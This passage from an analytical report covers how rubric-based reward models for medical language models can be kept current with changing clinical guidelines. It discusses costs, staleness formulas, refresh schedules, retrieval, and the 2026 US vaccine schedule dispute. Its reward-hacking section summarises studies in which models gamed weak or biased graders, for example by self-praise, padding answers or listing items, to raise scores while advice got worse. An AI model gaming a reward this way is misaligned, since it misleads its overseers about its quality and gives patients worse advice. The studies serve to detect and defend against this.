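Developers have to retrain a reward model only if they keep the standard in its weights, as Zheng and colleagues did. No published figures seem to exist for the cost of a second round of training. For a small model like theirs, paying physicians to check the corrected labels is likely to cost more than the computing.

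Training and evaluating the policy model in *Health-SCORE* took about 30 GPU-hours on one machine with eight A100 processors, or roughly four hours of running time. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about $60.

That figure is low partly because the team trained on part of a set of only 477 conversations, and because it covers GPUs but not fees for any outside model that graded the answers. Grading fees can add up quickly. The policy model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and an average of 11.5 criteria applied to each conversation, so one pass through 400 conversations would require 36,800 grading decisions. The design of the reward can also affect training time. In Tziakouri and Menolascina's radiology experiment, training took longer with a second language model as judge than with their joint reward.

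A commercial developer with a much larger model and more varied training data would pay far more than $60, but the amount is not public. Training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose other weights stay fixed, should be cheaper than training the whole model, though comparable prices for updating a medical model this way also seem to be unpublished.

Retesting takes clinicians' time as well as computing. A developer needs around 1,000 questions to rule out a drop in score of more than about two percentage points on advice that hasn't changed. If clinicians mark all the answers at three minutes each, that is 50 hours of work. For a small model, the retest could easily cost more than the training. The developer can save money by having a validated grader mark most of the answers and clinicians mark only a sample.

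Some developers already retrain their models every few months to add new abilities. For them, including revised rubrics may take little extra computing if the rubrics are ready in time.

### How much of a reward is out of date?

A developer deciding how often to refresh a reward needs to know how quickly it decays. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from a published study.

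Suppose that new evidence overtakes each recommendation at a constant rate of $r$ per day, that the guideline catches up $L$ days later, and that the developer refreshes the reward every $T$ days. On day $t$ after a refresh, the reward reflects the evidence as it stood $t + L$ days earlier. The chance that a given recommendation has been overtaken since then is $1 - e^{-r(t+L)}$. Averaging this over all the days from one refresh to the next gives the stale share, the average proportion of the reward's recommendations that are out of date:

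$$\text{stale share} = 1 - e^{-rL}\,\frac{1 - e^{-rT}}{rT}$$

The table uses NICE's drug rate of 0.00194 for $r$. A lag of 30 days is about how long NICE took to publish an update once it had a reason to make one. A lag of 152 days is the median time from search to publication for Cochrane's COVID-19 reviews.

| Refresh interval | Stale share, 30-day lag | Stale share, 152-day lag |
|---|---|---|
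| Continuous | 6% | 26% |
| 30 days | 8% | 28% |
| 90 days | 13% | 32% |
| 365 days | 32% | 47% |

Faster retraining cannot make up for a slow source. Retraining on the slow source every 90 days leaves about as much outdated advice as retraining on the fast source once a year. Even continuous retraining on the slow source leaves a quarter of the advice out of date, the same share as retraining on the fast source roughly every eight months.

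Funding the guideline may therefore do more good than funding retraining. Sixteen hours of screening a month is a modest expense for a company that trains language models. Paying for it would shorten the lag for everyone who uses the guideline, but the panel would have to prevent the company from influencing its recommendations.

#### How far to trust the rate

The rate rests on 135 updates and withdrawals of drug recommendations. One way to check whether it was roughly constant is to compare the lifespans it predicts with those that McFarlane and colleagues observed:

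| Share of recommendations ended | Drugs, predicted | Drugs, observed | All, predicted | All, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 148 days | 161 days | 186 days | 332 days |
| 50% | 357 days | 335 days | 448 days | 739 days |
| 75% | 715 days | 775 days | 897 days | 781 days |

A constant rate fits the drug recommendations fairly well but doesn't fit the full set, in which relatively few recommendations ended early and many ended at around the same time. The formula would give misleading results for advice on organising services, for example.

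The rate also includes events that didn't change the medical advice. Of the 954 updates and withdrawals across all of NICE's COVID-19 guidelines, 163 were minor, and some of the major ones left the wording unchanged. If half of the events for drugs changed the advice, the stale share with a 90-day refresh would be 7% for the fast source and 17% for the slow one.

Most fields of medicine also change more slowly than COVID-19 treatment did. The Australian stroke guideline had more than 300 recommendations in 2017, and Hill and colleagues report four major updates with 34 new or revised recommendations. If those changes took about three years, the rate was roughly 0.0001 per day, a twentieth of NICE's drug rate. With a 30-day lag and a yearly refresh, about 2% of the stroke advice in a reward would be out of date.

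### How often should a developer refresh?

The best interval balances the cost of refreshing against the harm from outdated advice. This is again an illustration. Let $C$ be the cost of one refresh and $k$ the daily cost of using a reward in which every recommendation is stale. Each refresh removes the staleness that has built up since the last one, which averages about $rT/2$ when the interval is short. The part of the daily cost that depends on the interval is then roughly:

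$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{krT}{2}$$

Frequent refreshes make the first term large and rare ones make the second term large. The total is lowest when the two are equal:

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{kr}}$$

If a refresh costs as much as ten days of using a completely stale reward ($C/k$ = 10 days), the best interval between refreshes is about 100 days at NICE's drug rate and about 15 months at the stroke guideline's rate.

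The best interval between refreshes scales with the square root of the cost of a refresh, so making a refresh ten times cheaper shortens the interval only from about 100 days to 32. Errors in the cost estimates also matter fairly little, because refreshing twice or half as often as the ideal raises the total cost by only 25%.

The approximation behind this formula ignores the lag $L$. In a fuller calculation, the best interval is slightly longer for a slow source, because each refresh may bring in advice that is already out of date.

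Nobody has a good estimate of $k$, which depends on how many people follow the model's advice and what happens to them. It also differs greatly between recommendations. Outdated advice on corticosteroids in severe COVID-19 could lead to deaths, whereas outdated advice on remdesivir mattered less. A fixed schedule treats both the same, so a developer would do better to keep the regular schedule but add an unscheduled refresh whenever a panel reverses a strong recommendation about a life-threatening illness.

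### Cheaper routes

Developers can avoid part of the cost of a full refresh, but each shortcut leaves something out of date.

| Route | When the new advice takes effect | What stays uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain only on affected questions | after a shorter training run | criteria without links, and related questions the training did not include |
| Replace the text the grader retrieves | at once for scores, after retraining for answers | the policy model's habits, and the grader's own outdated knowledge |
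| Look up the guideline for each answer | as soon as the index is updated | the reward, and the model's answers when it does not use the lookup |
| Put the criteria in the prompt | at once | the reward and the model's weights |

#### Retraining on the affected questions

If recommendations change at the rate of NICE's drug recommendations, about 16% change at least once in 90 days. A developer could train only on the questions linked to the changed recommendations, plus an equal number of other questions to keep the model from forgetting unchanged advice. If questions are spread evenly over the recommendations, this is about a third of the full set.

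No study seems to have tested whether this method works as well as full retraining for a medical reward model. The greatest risk is to advice related to the revision, so the unchanged questions should include those closest to it. The developer still has to retest the whole model, so the method saves computing, which may be the smaller expense, but little of the clinicians' time.

#### Replacing the text the grader reads

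To update a grader that retrieves guideline text, like Med-PRM, the developer only has to replace the document and test the grader on the new edition.

Preparing for a refresh this way takes few resources, but the policy model still has to train on the new scores.

#### Looking up the guideline when the model answers

A model can also consult the current guideline each time it answers. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for 300 NICE guidelines, divided into 10,195 passages. The system searches the passages by both keywords and meaning. To limit computation, a slower and more accurate model reorders only the top 15 results, and the language model writes its answer from the best ten.

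The system costs about $0.015 per question, including the model that writes the answer. Developers can add a revised guideline to the index without retraining anything. Unlike the cost of a refresh, the system's cost grows with use. A million questions a month would cost about $15,000, even if no guideline had changed.

In a test with 7,901 questions, the search ranked the right passage in its top ten 99.1% of the time. A language model had written each question from the passage the search was supposed to find, so questions from real users would probably be harder. On a separate set of 70 questions, the NICE text supported 34.8% of the claims in o4-mini's answers without the system and 99.5% with it.

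Seven clinicians also judged the answers to those 70 questions. On average, they considered three of o4-mini's answers and one of GPT-4.1's unsafe. Most of the unsafe answers were incomplete; for example, they left out some criteria for cancer screening. The automatic score did not detect these omissions because it measures only whether the text supports what an answer includes. ChronoEvo found a similar weakness in models that were given the revised text.

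A lookup is also only as current as its index, which in this case was a copy of NICE's guidelines from 16 July 2025. Searching NICE's website directly would avoid that problem, but it was less reliable when Lewis and colleagues tested it. With a web search restricted to the site, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 88.3% for supported claims, compared with 99.1% using their index. Neither method can detect an error in the guideline itself.

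#### Putting the criteria in the prompt

*Health-SCORE* tested an even simpler method, adding the relevant criteria to the prompt without any training. With GPT-5, this raised the context awareness score on HealthBench's health data tasks from 22.5% to 49.7% and accuracy from 64.4% to 68.6%. The criteria took up about 430 tokens per conversation on average.

These criteria described good answers in general, so the large gain in context awareness is little evidence of whether a model would follow a revised treatment recommendation. A developer could add such recommendations to the prompt in the same way, but would again need a lookup to find the ones relevant to each question.

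#### When the reward stays old

Looking up guidelines at answer time can hide an outdated reward. Suppose a developer keeps the index current but leaves the old rubrics in place. Users get the new advice as long as the model follows the retrieved text. At the next training run, though, the old rubrics penalise answers that follow the new guideline. If the guideline text is in the prompt during training, the model learns to disregard it on the questions where the advice has changed, and the developer pays for lookups that the model ignores. Before any further training, the developer should at least remove the stale criteria, which costs far less than writing and testing new ones.

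## What happens when the living source is wrong, disputed or abandoned?

A reward based on a guideline has the guideline's faults, and faster updates only introduce them sooner. Panels rely partly on opinion, official advice can change for political reasons, and guideline programmes run out of money. A model can also learn to game a rubric that is up to date.

### Should rewards follow outcomes instead of guidelines?

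Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, object to treating guidelines as ground truth at all. They want developers to train and test medical AI mainly on records that pair a real patient's treatment with what happened next. Among the recent general-purpose medical models they compared, only a few small ones trained on electronic health records used such data. The large language models learned about treatment from text.

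They object that guidelines go stale and that a panel has to keep its advice simple enough for people to follow. Their example is a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet. The swelling was a side effect of diltiazem, and the furosemide she was taking for it was lowering her potassium. Her physician stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. OpenEvidence, in an answer it described as guideline-directed, recommended raising the dose of furosemide and adding two more drugs. A rubric copied from the heart failure guideline would probably have rewarded that answer, though one hand-picked case can't show how common the problem is.

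#### The audit of HealthBench Professional

Kaul and Khurshid also looked at how closely physicians' own criteria follow guidelines. HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations with medical professionals and 1,135 criteria from clinicians. They set aside 150 criteria on non-clinical matters such as formatting. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the other 985 with guidelines and similar documents:

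| What the document contains | Criteria | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A passage that supports the criterion | 881 | 89.4% |
| Nothing on the point | 67 | 6.8% |
| Something that contradicts the criterion | 28 | 2.8% |
| An acknowledged lack of evidence or consensus | 9 | 0.9% |

The estimated supported share was about 86%, after checking results by hand and allowing for an error rate of up to 3%. In large studies of actual practice, only 55% to 60% of care followed guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid suspect that experts defer to documents when grading in the abstract and use more of their own judgement with patients. The comparison is loose because some departures from guidelines come from outdated training or lack of knowledge, which a reward should not reflect.

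The audit is encouraging for developers who want to link criteria to guidelines, because almost nine in ten clinical criteria could be linked. The 28 contradictions deserve a closer look, since each could be a physician's mistake, an outdated guideline or a justified exception. Some could also be errors in the audit, because a 3% error rate across 985 criteria would produce about 30 errors.

Asking more physicians doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the original HealthBench, GPT-4.1 and two clinicians judged whether answers were factually accurate in 5,105 cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Kaul and Khurshid calculated that these judgements are compatible with GPT-4.1 being right as little as 66.2% of the time or as much as 100%. These figures are limits, not estimates, and agreement alone can't narrow them.

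#### What outcomes can and can't replace

Kaul and Khurshid concede that most databases of medical records are too fragmented for large-scale training. They also discuss privacy and the flaws of randomised trials, which may have too few patients, lose some of them or recruit unusually healthy ones. They propose a gradual shift over several years.

Confounding may be harder to handle than any of these. Doctors choose treatments partly by how ill a patient is, so patients who receive a drug can do worse than others even if the drug helps. Kaul and Khurshid suggest building tests by analysing records as if they came from a trial, but this can only adjust for differences that appear in the records. A reward trained on the early, conflicting records of corticosteroids for COVID-19 could easily have been wrong about whether they help.

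Outcome records also contain nothing about a new drug until doctors have prescribed it to many people, whereas a panel can recommend it as soon as the trials report results. For now, outcomes look more useful for testing than for training. A developer could train a model on the guideline, then test how well it predicts the results of trials published after its training data ended. If the model's predictions were consistently better than the guideline's advice on some question, the panel would have good reason to reopen that question.

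### When advice changes but the evidence does not

Wyer, Gabbay and Suh (2024) report in *Why all clinical guideline recommendations are 'Conditional'* that panels adopting GRADE often lowered their ratings of evidence and recommendations from one edition to the next, although the evidence was the same. Observers of respected panels in three countries also found that members interpreted research through habits of practice they shared with colleagues, so a different panel might have given different advice based on the same trials.

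A program that compares editions would correctly flag a recommendation's drop from strong to conditional as a substantive change, but the developer should not conclude that the treatment works less well than before.

#### The dispute over childhood vaccines

A political dispute has left the United States with two competing standards for childhood vaccination. In December 2025, President Trump asked the health department to compare American advice with that of other wealthy countries. The department found that the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than any of them, according to the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026).

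In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) cut the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating all children to 11. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) gives the previous number as 18, while WFAE's *Trump and RFK Jr. try again to upend vaccines for kids* (2026) gives it as 17. The CDC now recommended some vaccines, including those against influenza, rotavirus and hepatitis B, only for high-risk children or after a discussion with a doctor.

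The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) responded on 26 January with its own schedule, which still covered 18 diseases. It announced that it "no longer endorses" the CDC's schedule, as Reyner reported in *Pediatrics Group Breaks With CDC on 2026 Child Vaccines* (2026). The AAP's advice had hardly changed since August 2025, according to HealthDay's *AAP Issues Updated Childhood and Adolescent Immunization Schedule* (2026), and the American Medical Association and several other societies endorsed it.

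Medical groups also won a court order halting the CDC's new vaccine schedule, as Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal* reports. In March a federal judge in Boston froze the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. The judge ruled that most of the members appointed by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. were unqualified, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*.

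On 10 August Trump signed an executive order that again recommended the shorter list and called for splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into three injections. The Association of Health Care Journalists (2026) pointed out that the order could not legally change the schedule, because only the CDC's director can do that, after an open meeting of the advisory committee. More than 210 organisations opposed the order, and several large children's hospitals kept to the AAP's schedule, according to MundoNow's *Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026). Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that appeals judges have questioned the ruling against the committee, so the legal position could still change.

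The administration argues that its list matches practice in comparable countries and gives parents more choice. Countries can reasonably give different advice based on the same trials, because disease rates, costs and values differ. But a shorter list abroad is not evidence that a vaccine has stopped working. The AAP's president, Andrew Racine, said that the science "has not changed", according to the Associated Press' *Trump signs order calling for spacing out childhood vaccines* (2026). Trump also suggested that vaccines might contribute to autism, a claim that decades of studies contradict.

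#### What the dispute would do to a reward

Suppose a parent asks whether a healthy baby should have the rotavirus vaccine. In January, a reward tied to the CDC's schedule would have stopped giving full marks for a plain "yes", then started again when the court blocked the change. In August, the reward would have switched once more if software had misread the executive order as a new schedule. A reward tied to the AAP's schedule would have stayed the same throughout.

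A record with only a start date and an end date can't represent advice that a court has suspended and may reinstate. The record also needs a status field, and somebody has to read the ruling to fill it in.

Judging each change by the reasons published with it is better than switching permanently to the AAP. The switch would settle this dispute, but a professional society might be wrong in the next one. WHO's panel revised its advice on remdesivir in 2023 partly because it had lowered its threshold for a worthwhile benefit. No trial result required the lower threshold, but the panel explained it, so a reviewer could accept it. A change published without a new assessment of benefits and harms should stay out of the reward until a person has examined it.

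### When a source stops

The Australian COVID-19 Taskforce lost its funding in December 2022 and then stopped adding evidence that was unlikely to change its advice. *The BMJ* published its last version of the WHO drug guideline in November 2023. Software that checked either source only for new versions could easily have treated the lack of updates as a sign that nothing had changed.

A source can also stop being updated while it still officially exists. In August 2026 US regulators approved Moderna's mRNA influenza vaccine for adults aged 50 and over, but the frozen federal committee could not recommend it. Money Talks News reports that Kennedy had not seated replacement members and that physicians' groups had written their own guidance on that season's vaccines. A reward that treated the missing recommendation as advice against the vaccine would have penalised correct answers.

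Source material can disappear. The New Republic reported that the Trump administration had been removing datasets and studies from national libraries. Developers should therefore keep dated copies of the text their criteria are based on, if their licences allow it.

An expiry date would stop a reward from relying indefinitely on advice that nobody maintains. If new evidence overtakes recommendations at a constant rate $r$ per day, a share $q$ of them will be out of date after:

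$$t = \frac{-\ln(1-q)}{r}$$

For $q$ = 10%, that is 54 days at the rate NICE revised its COVID-19 drug recommendations and almost three years at the Australian stroke guideline's rate. A single expiry date for all of medicine would be far too long for the COVID-19 recommendations and needlessly short for the stroke guideline.

When the date arrives, about 90% of the recommendations should still be sound, so deleting them all would do more harm than good. The developer could ask a clinician to compare them with another maintained guideline, starting with those where wrong advice could be fatal.

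### Speed and bad trials

A panel that reacts quickly to new trials can react quickly to flawed ones too. One precaution is to require new advice to stand for a set period, such as 30 days, before it enters the reward. This might have kept out advice based on the large hydroxychloroquine analysis that *The Lancet* retracted within weeks. It would not have kept out advice based on the Egyptian ivermectin trial, which influenced several meta-analyses before its withdrawal.

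Waiting also delays good advice, which adds to the lag $L$ in the earlier formula for the stale share. With a refresh every 90 days, raising the lag from 30 to 60 days increases the stale share from 13% to 18% at NICE's drug rate. At the stroke guideline's rate, the increase is only about 0.3 percentage points.

Waiting to adopt a change does little harm where advice changes slowly, but it is harmful in fast-moving fields, where unreliable trials probably matter most. Wyer and colleagues advise panels to separate well-researched, stable questions from those that are still developing quickly, and to accept that advice on the latter will be provisional. A developer could do something similar by waiting only when a change depends on a preprint or a single small trial.

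A panel's deliberation already serves as a waiting period. WHO took 72 days over corticosteroids, and waiting another 30 would have delayed life-saving advice for little extra safety. A 30-day wait makes more sense for software alerts that no panel has reviewed.

### When AI helps write the standard

Systems such as GUIDE can already draft recommendations. If a developer trains a model on those drafts and a panel uses that model for its next update, an error in the drafts could be repeated in the update. For example, if the first system misses a trial of a useful drug and the guideline leaves out the drug, the next model would get no reward for mentioning it and would become less likely to detect the omission.

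The studies of GUIDE and otto-SR do not measure this effect, because they assessed the drafts and reviews, not models trained on them. There is some evidence about the individual steps. The New Republic reports that an AI review tool can select different studies when asked the same question again, and that many tools cannot search all the databases. The second problem is more worrying here, because a system without access to paywalled journals would miss the same trials at every update, while random omissions would tend to vary.

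Kaul and Khurshid tested what a model does when its reference lacks something important, using the case of a woman whose pancreatitis cleared up after she took ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. They gave Gemini the drug's official label and suggested that ivacaftor would be ineffective for her. Three versions of Gemini, one older and two recent, agreed. When the researchers added the published case report, the models answered that the drug was effective, with low certainty. The models also correctly rejected the drug for an invented patient whose pancreatitis came from alcohol.

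A single case report is weak evidence about a drug, and the researchers chose the example to expose the flaw. Still, the newer models made the same mistake as the old one until they received better evidence, so developers can't count on a stronger model to fill a gap in the source.

A rough calculation shows why human checking matters so much. Let $e_n$ be the share of recommendations with an AI error after update $n$. Each update introduces new errors at a rate $\epsilon$ and brings back a share $g$ of the old ones, and reviewers catch a share $h$ of both:

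$$e_{n+1} = (1-h)(\epsilon + g\,e_n), \qquad e_\infty = \frac{(1-h)\,\epsilon}{1-(1-h)\,g}$$

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 5% and every surviving error returns, so $g$ is 1. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the long-run error rate is 1.25%, slightly above the 1% expected without the loop. If they catch only 20%, the long-run rate is 20%, compared with 4% without the loop. These numbers are invented, and reviewers may find old errors harder to catch than new ones because old errors look like established advice. Having people repeat part of the literature search would help, as would drafting the guideline with a different model from the one being trained.

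### Gaming a rubric that is up to date

The policy model may learn to get higher scores from the grader without giving better advice, even if every criterion matches the current guideline. Three studies from 2026 observed this in medical training runs.

#### Weak graders

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with two different graders. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria each grader had newly marked as met. Three stronger models judged the same answers, and the researchers counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

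With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of new credits that were wrong in the medical run rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

Both graders mistakenly gave full credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, treated implied claims as stated, and accepted answers that were only roughly on topic. Such mistakes would be particularly likely with changes to a dose or patient group, because an answer can name the right drug and still get the dose or group wrong.

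Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require stronger judges. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. Under the weak grader, the probability without the rubric stopped rising relative to the probability with it at about the time real quality peaked, although the training reward kept climbing. A developer could use this sign to decide when to stop a refresh.

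Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a grader. Ordinary training on HealthBench raised Qwen3-4B's score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the grader also gave a bonus for answers that praised themselves, the score fell to 36.1. With a bonus for particular words instead, it was 44.4. These runs show how much harm a bias can do once a model learns to exploit it, but not how often graders have such biases.

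#### Rubrics that add up points

A strong grader does not fix a rubric that rewards the wrong mix of things. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared a medical model's scores for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was scored on HealthBench's detailed criteria, and appropriateness on physician-written criteria kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Another language model judged the answers.

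| Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Trained with the weighted sum, the model learned to earn easy points. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question. Shortening answers by 42% did not change their appropriateness, so length was not the root cause.

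The researchers also edited answers to 300 clinical cases to see how each kind of edit changed the reward. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. This is a problem for rewards linked to guidelines because the most important recommendation is often what a panel revises, so a developer could correct the criterion perfectly and see little change in the model's answers.

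ProRubric puts related criteria into groups, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also lists a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points. This recovered part of the lost appropriateness, though the trained model still scored well below the untrained one.

However, grouping makes outdated criteria more harmful. Suppose a rubric has five equal criteria, three about treatment and two about communication, and one treatment criterion is out of date. An answer that gives the new advice and meets the other four criteria scores 0.80 with a simple sum. If the three treatment criteria form a group, the same answer loses all three points and scores 0.40. An otherwise identical answer with the old advice scores 1.00 either way, so grouping triples the penalty for giving the new advice. Developers should group criteria only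 if they can keep them current.

### Safeguards against a mistaken change

Comparing several sources would have caught the vaccine dispute immediately, because the CDC and the AAP disagreed in public. Counting how many organisations back each position is less reliable. Reyner reports that twelve organisations endorsed the AAP's schedule, but that does not amount to twelve separate reviews of the evidence. In 2020, a count would have favoured remdesivir, because most guidelines with a view on it did, even though WHO advised against it.

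The first panel to act on a good new trial will disagree with all the others. The US guideline recommended dexamethasone more than two months before WHO did, and a rule that froze every disputed criterion would have held back that advice. Disagreement should therefore prompt a review of the criterion rather than settle the answer automatically.

A person needs to do that review, at least when a recommendation reverses. The work is manageable because even at NICE's rate for drug recommendations, only about 35 of 200 change in 90 days, and few of those changes are reversals. The reviewer's main job is to find out what new evidence or reasoning supports the change. Reviewers can be wrong, especially about a practice they have followed for years, such as using compression stockings after a stroke. A reviewer who refuses a change should give written reasons, and the refusal should lapse after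 a set time unless a second reviewer renews it.

Rolling back the reward works better than rolling back the model trained on it. If a court blocks a new schedule, a developer with dated records can restore the old criteria the same day, but restoring the model's earlier weights would also discard everything else it has learned since. While a change is in dispute, it is safer to give the model the advice as text when it answers and wait to train on it.

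The rubric can also give credit for reporting a disagreement. A good answer about the rotavirus vaccine would recommend it, mention that federal officials tried to narrow the advice, and explain that no new safety finding prompted them. The criterion has to be that specific because, if it rewarded any mention of controversy, a model could earn the points by telling parents that scientists are divided over whether vaccines cause autism.
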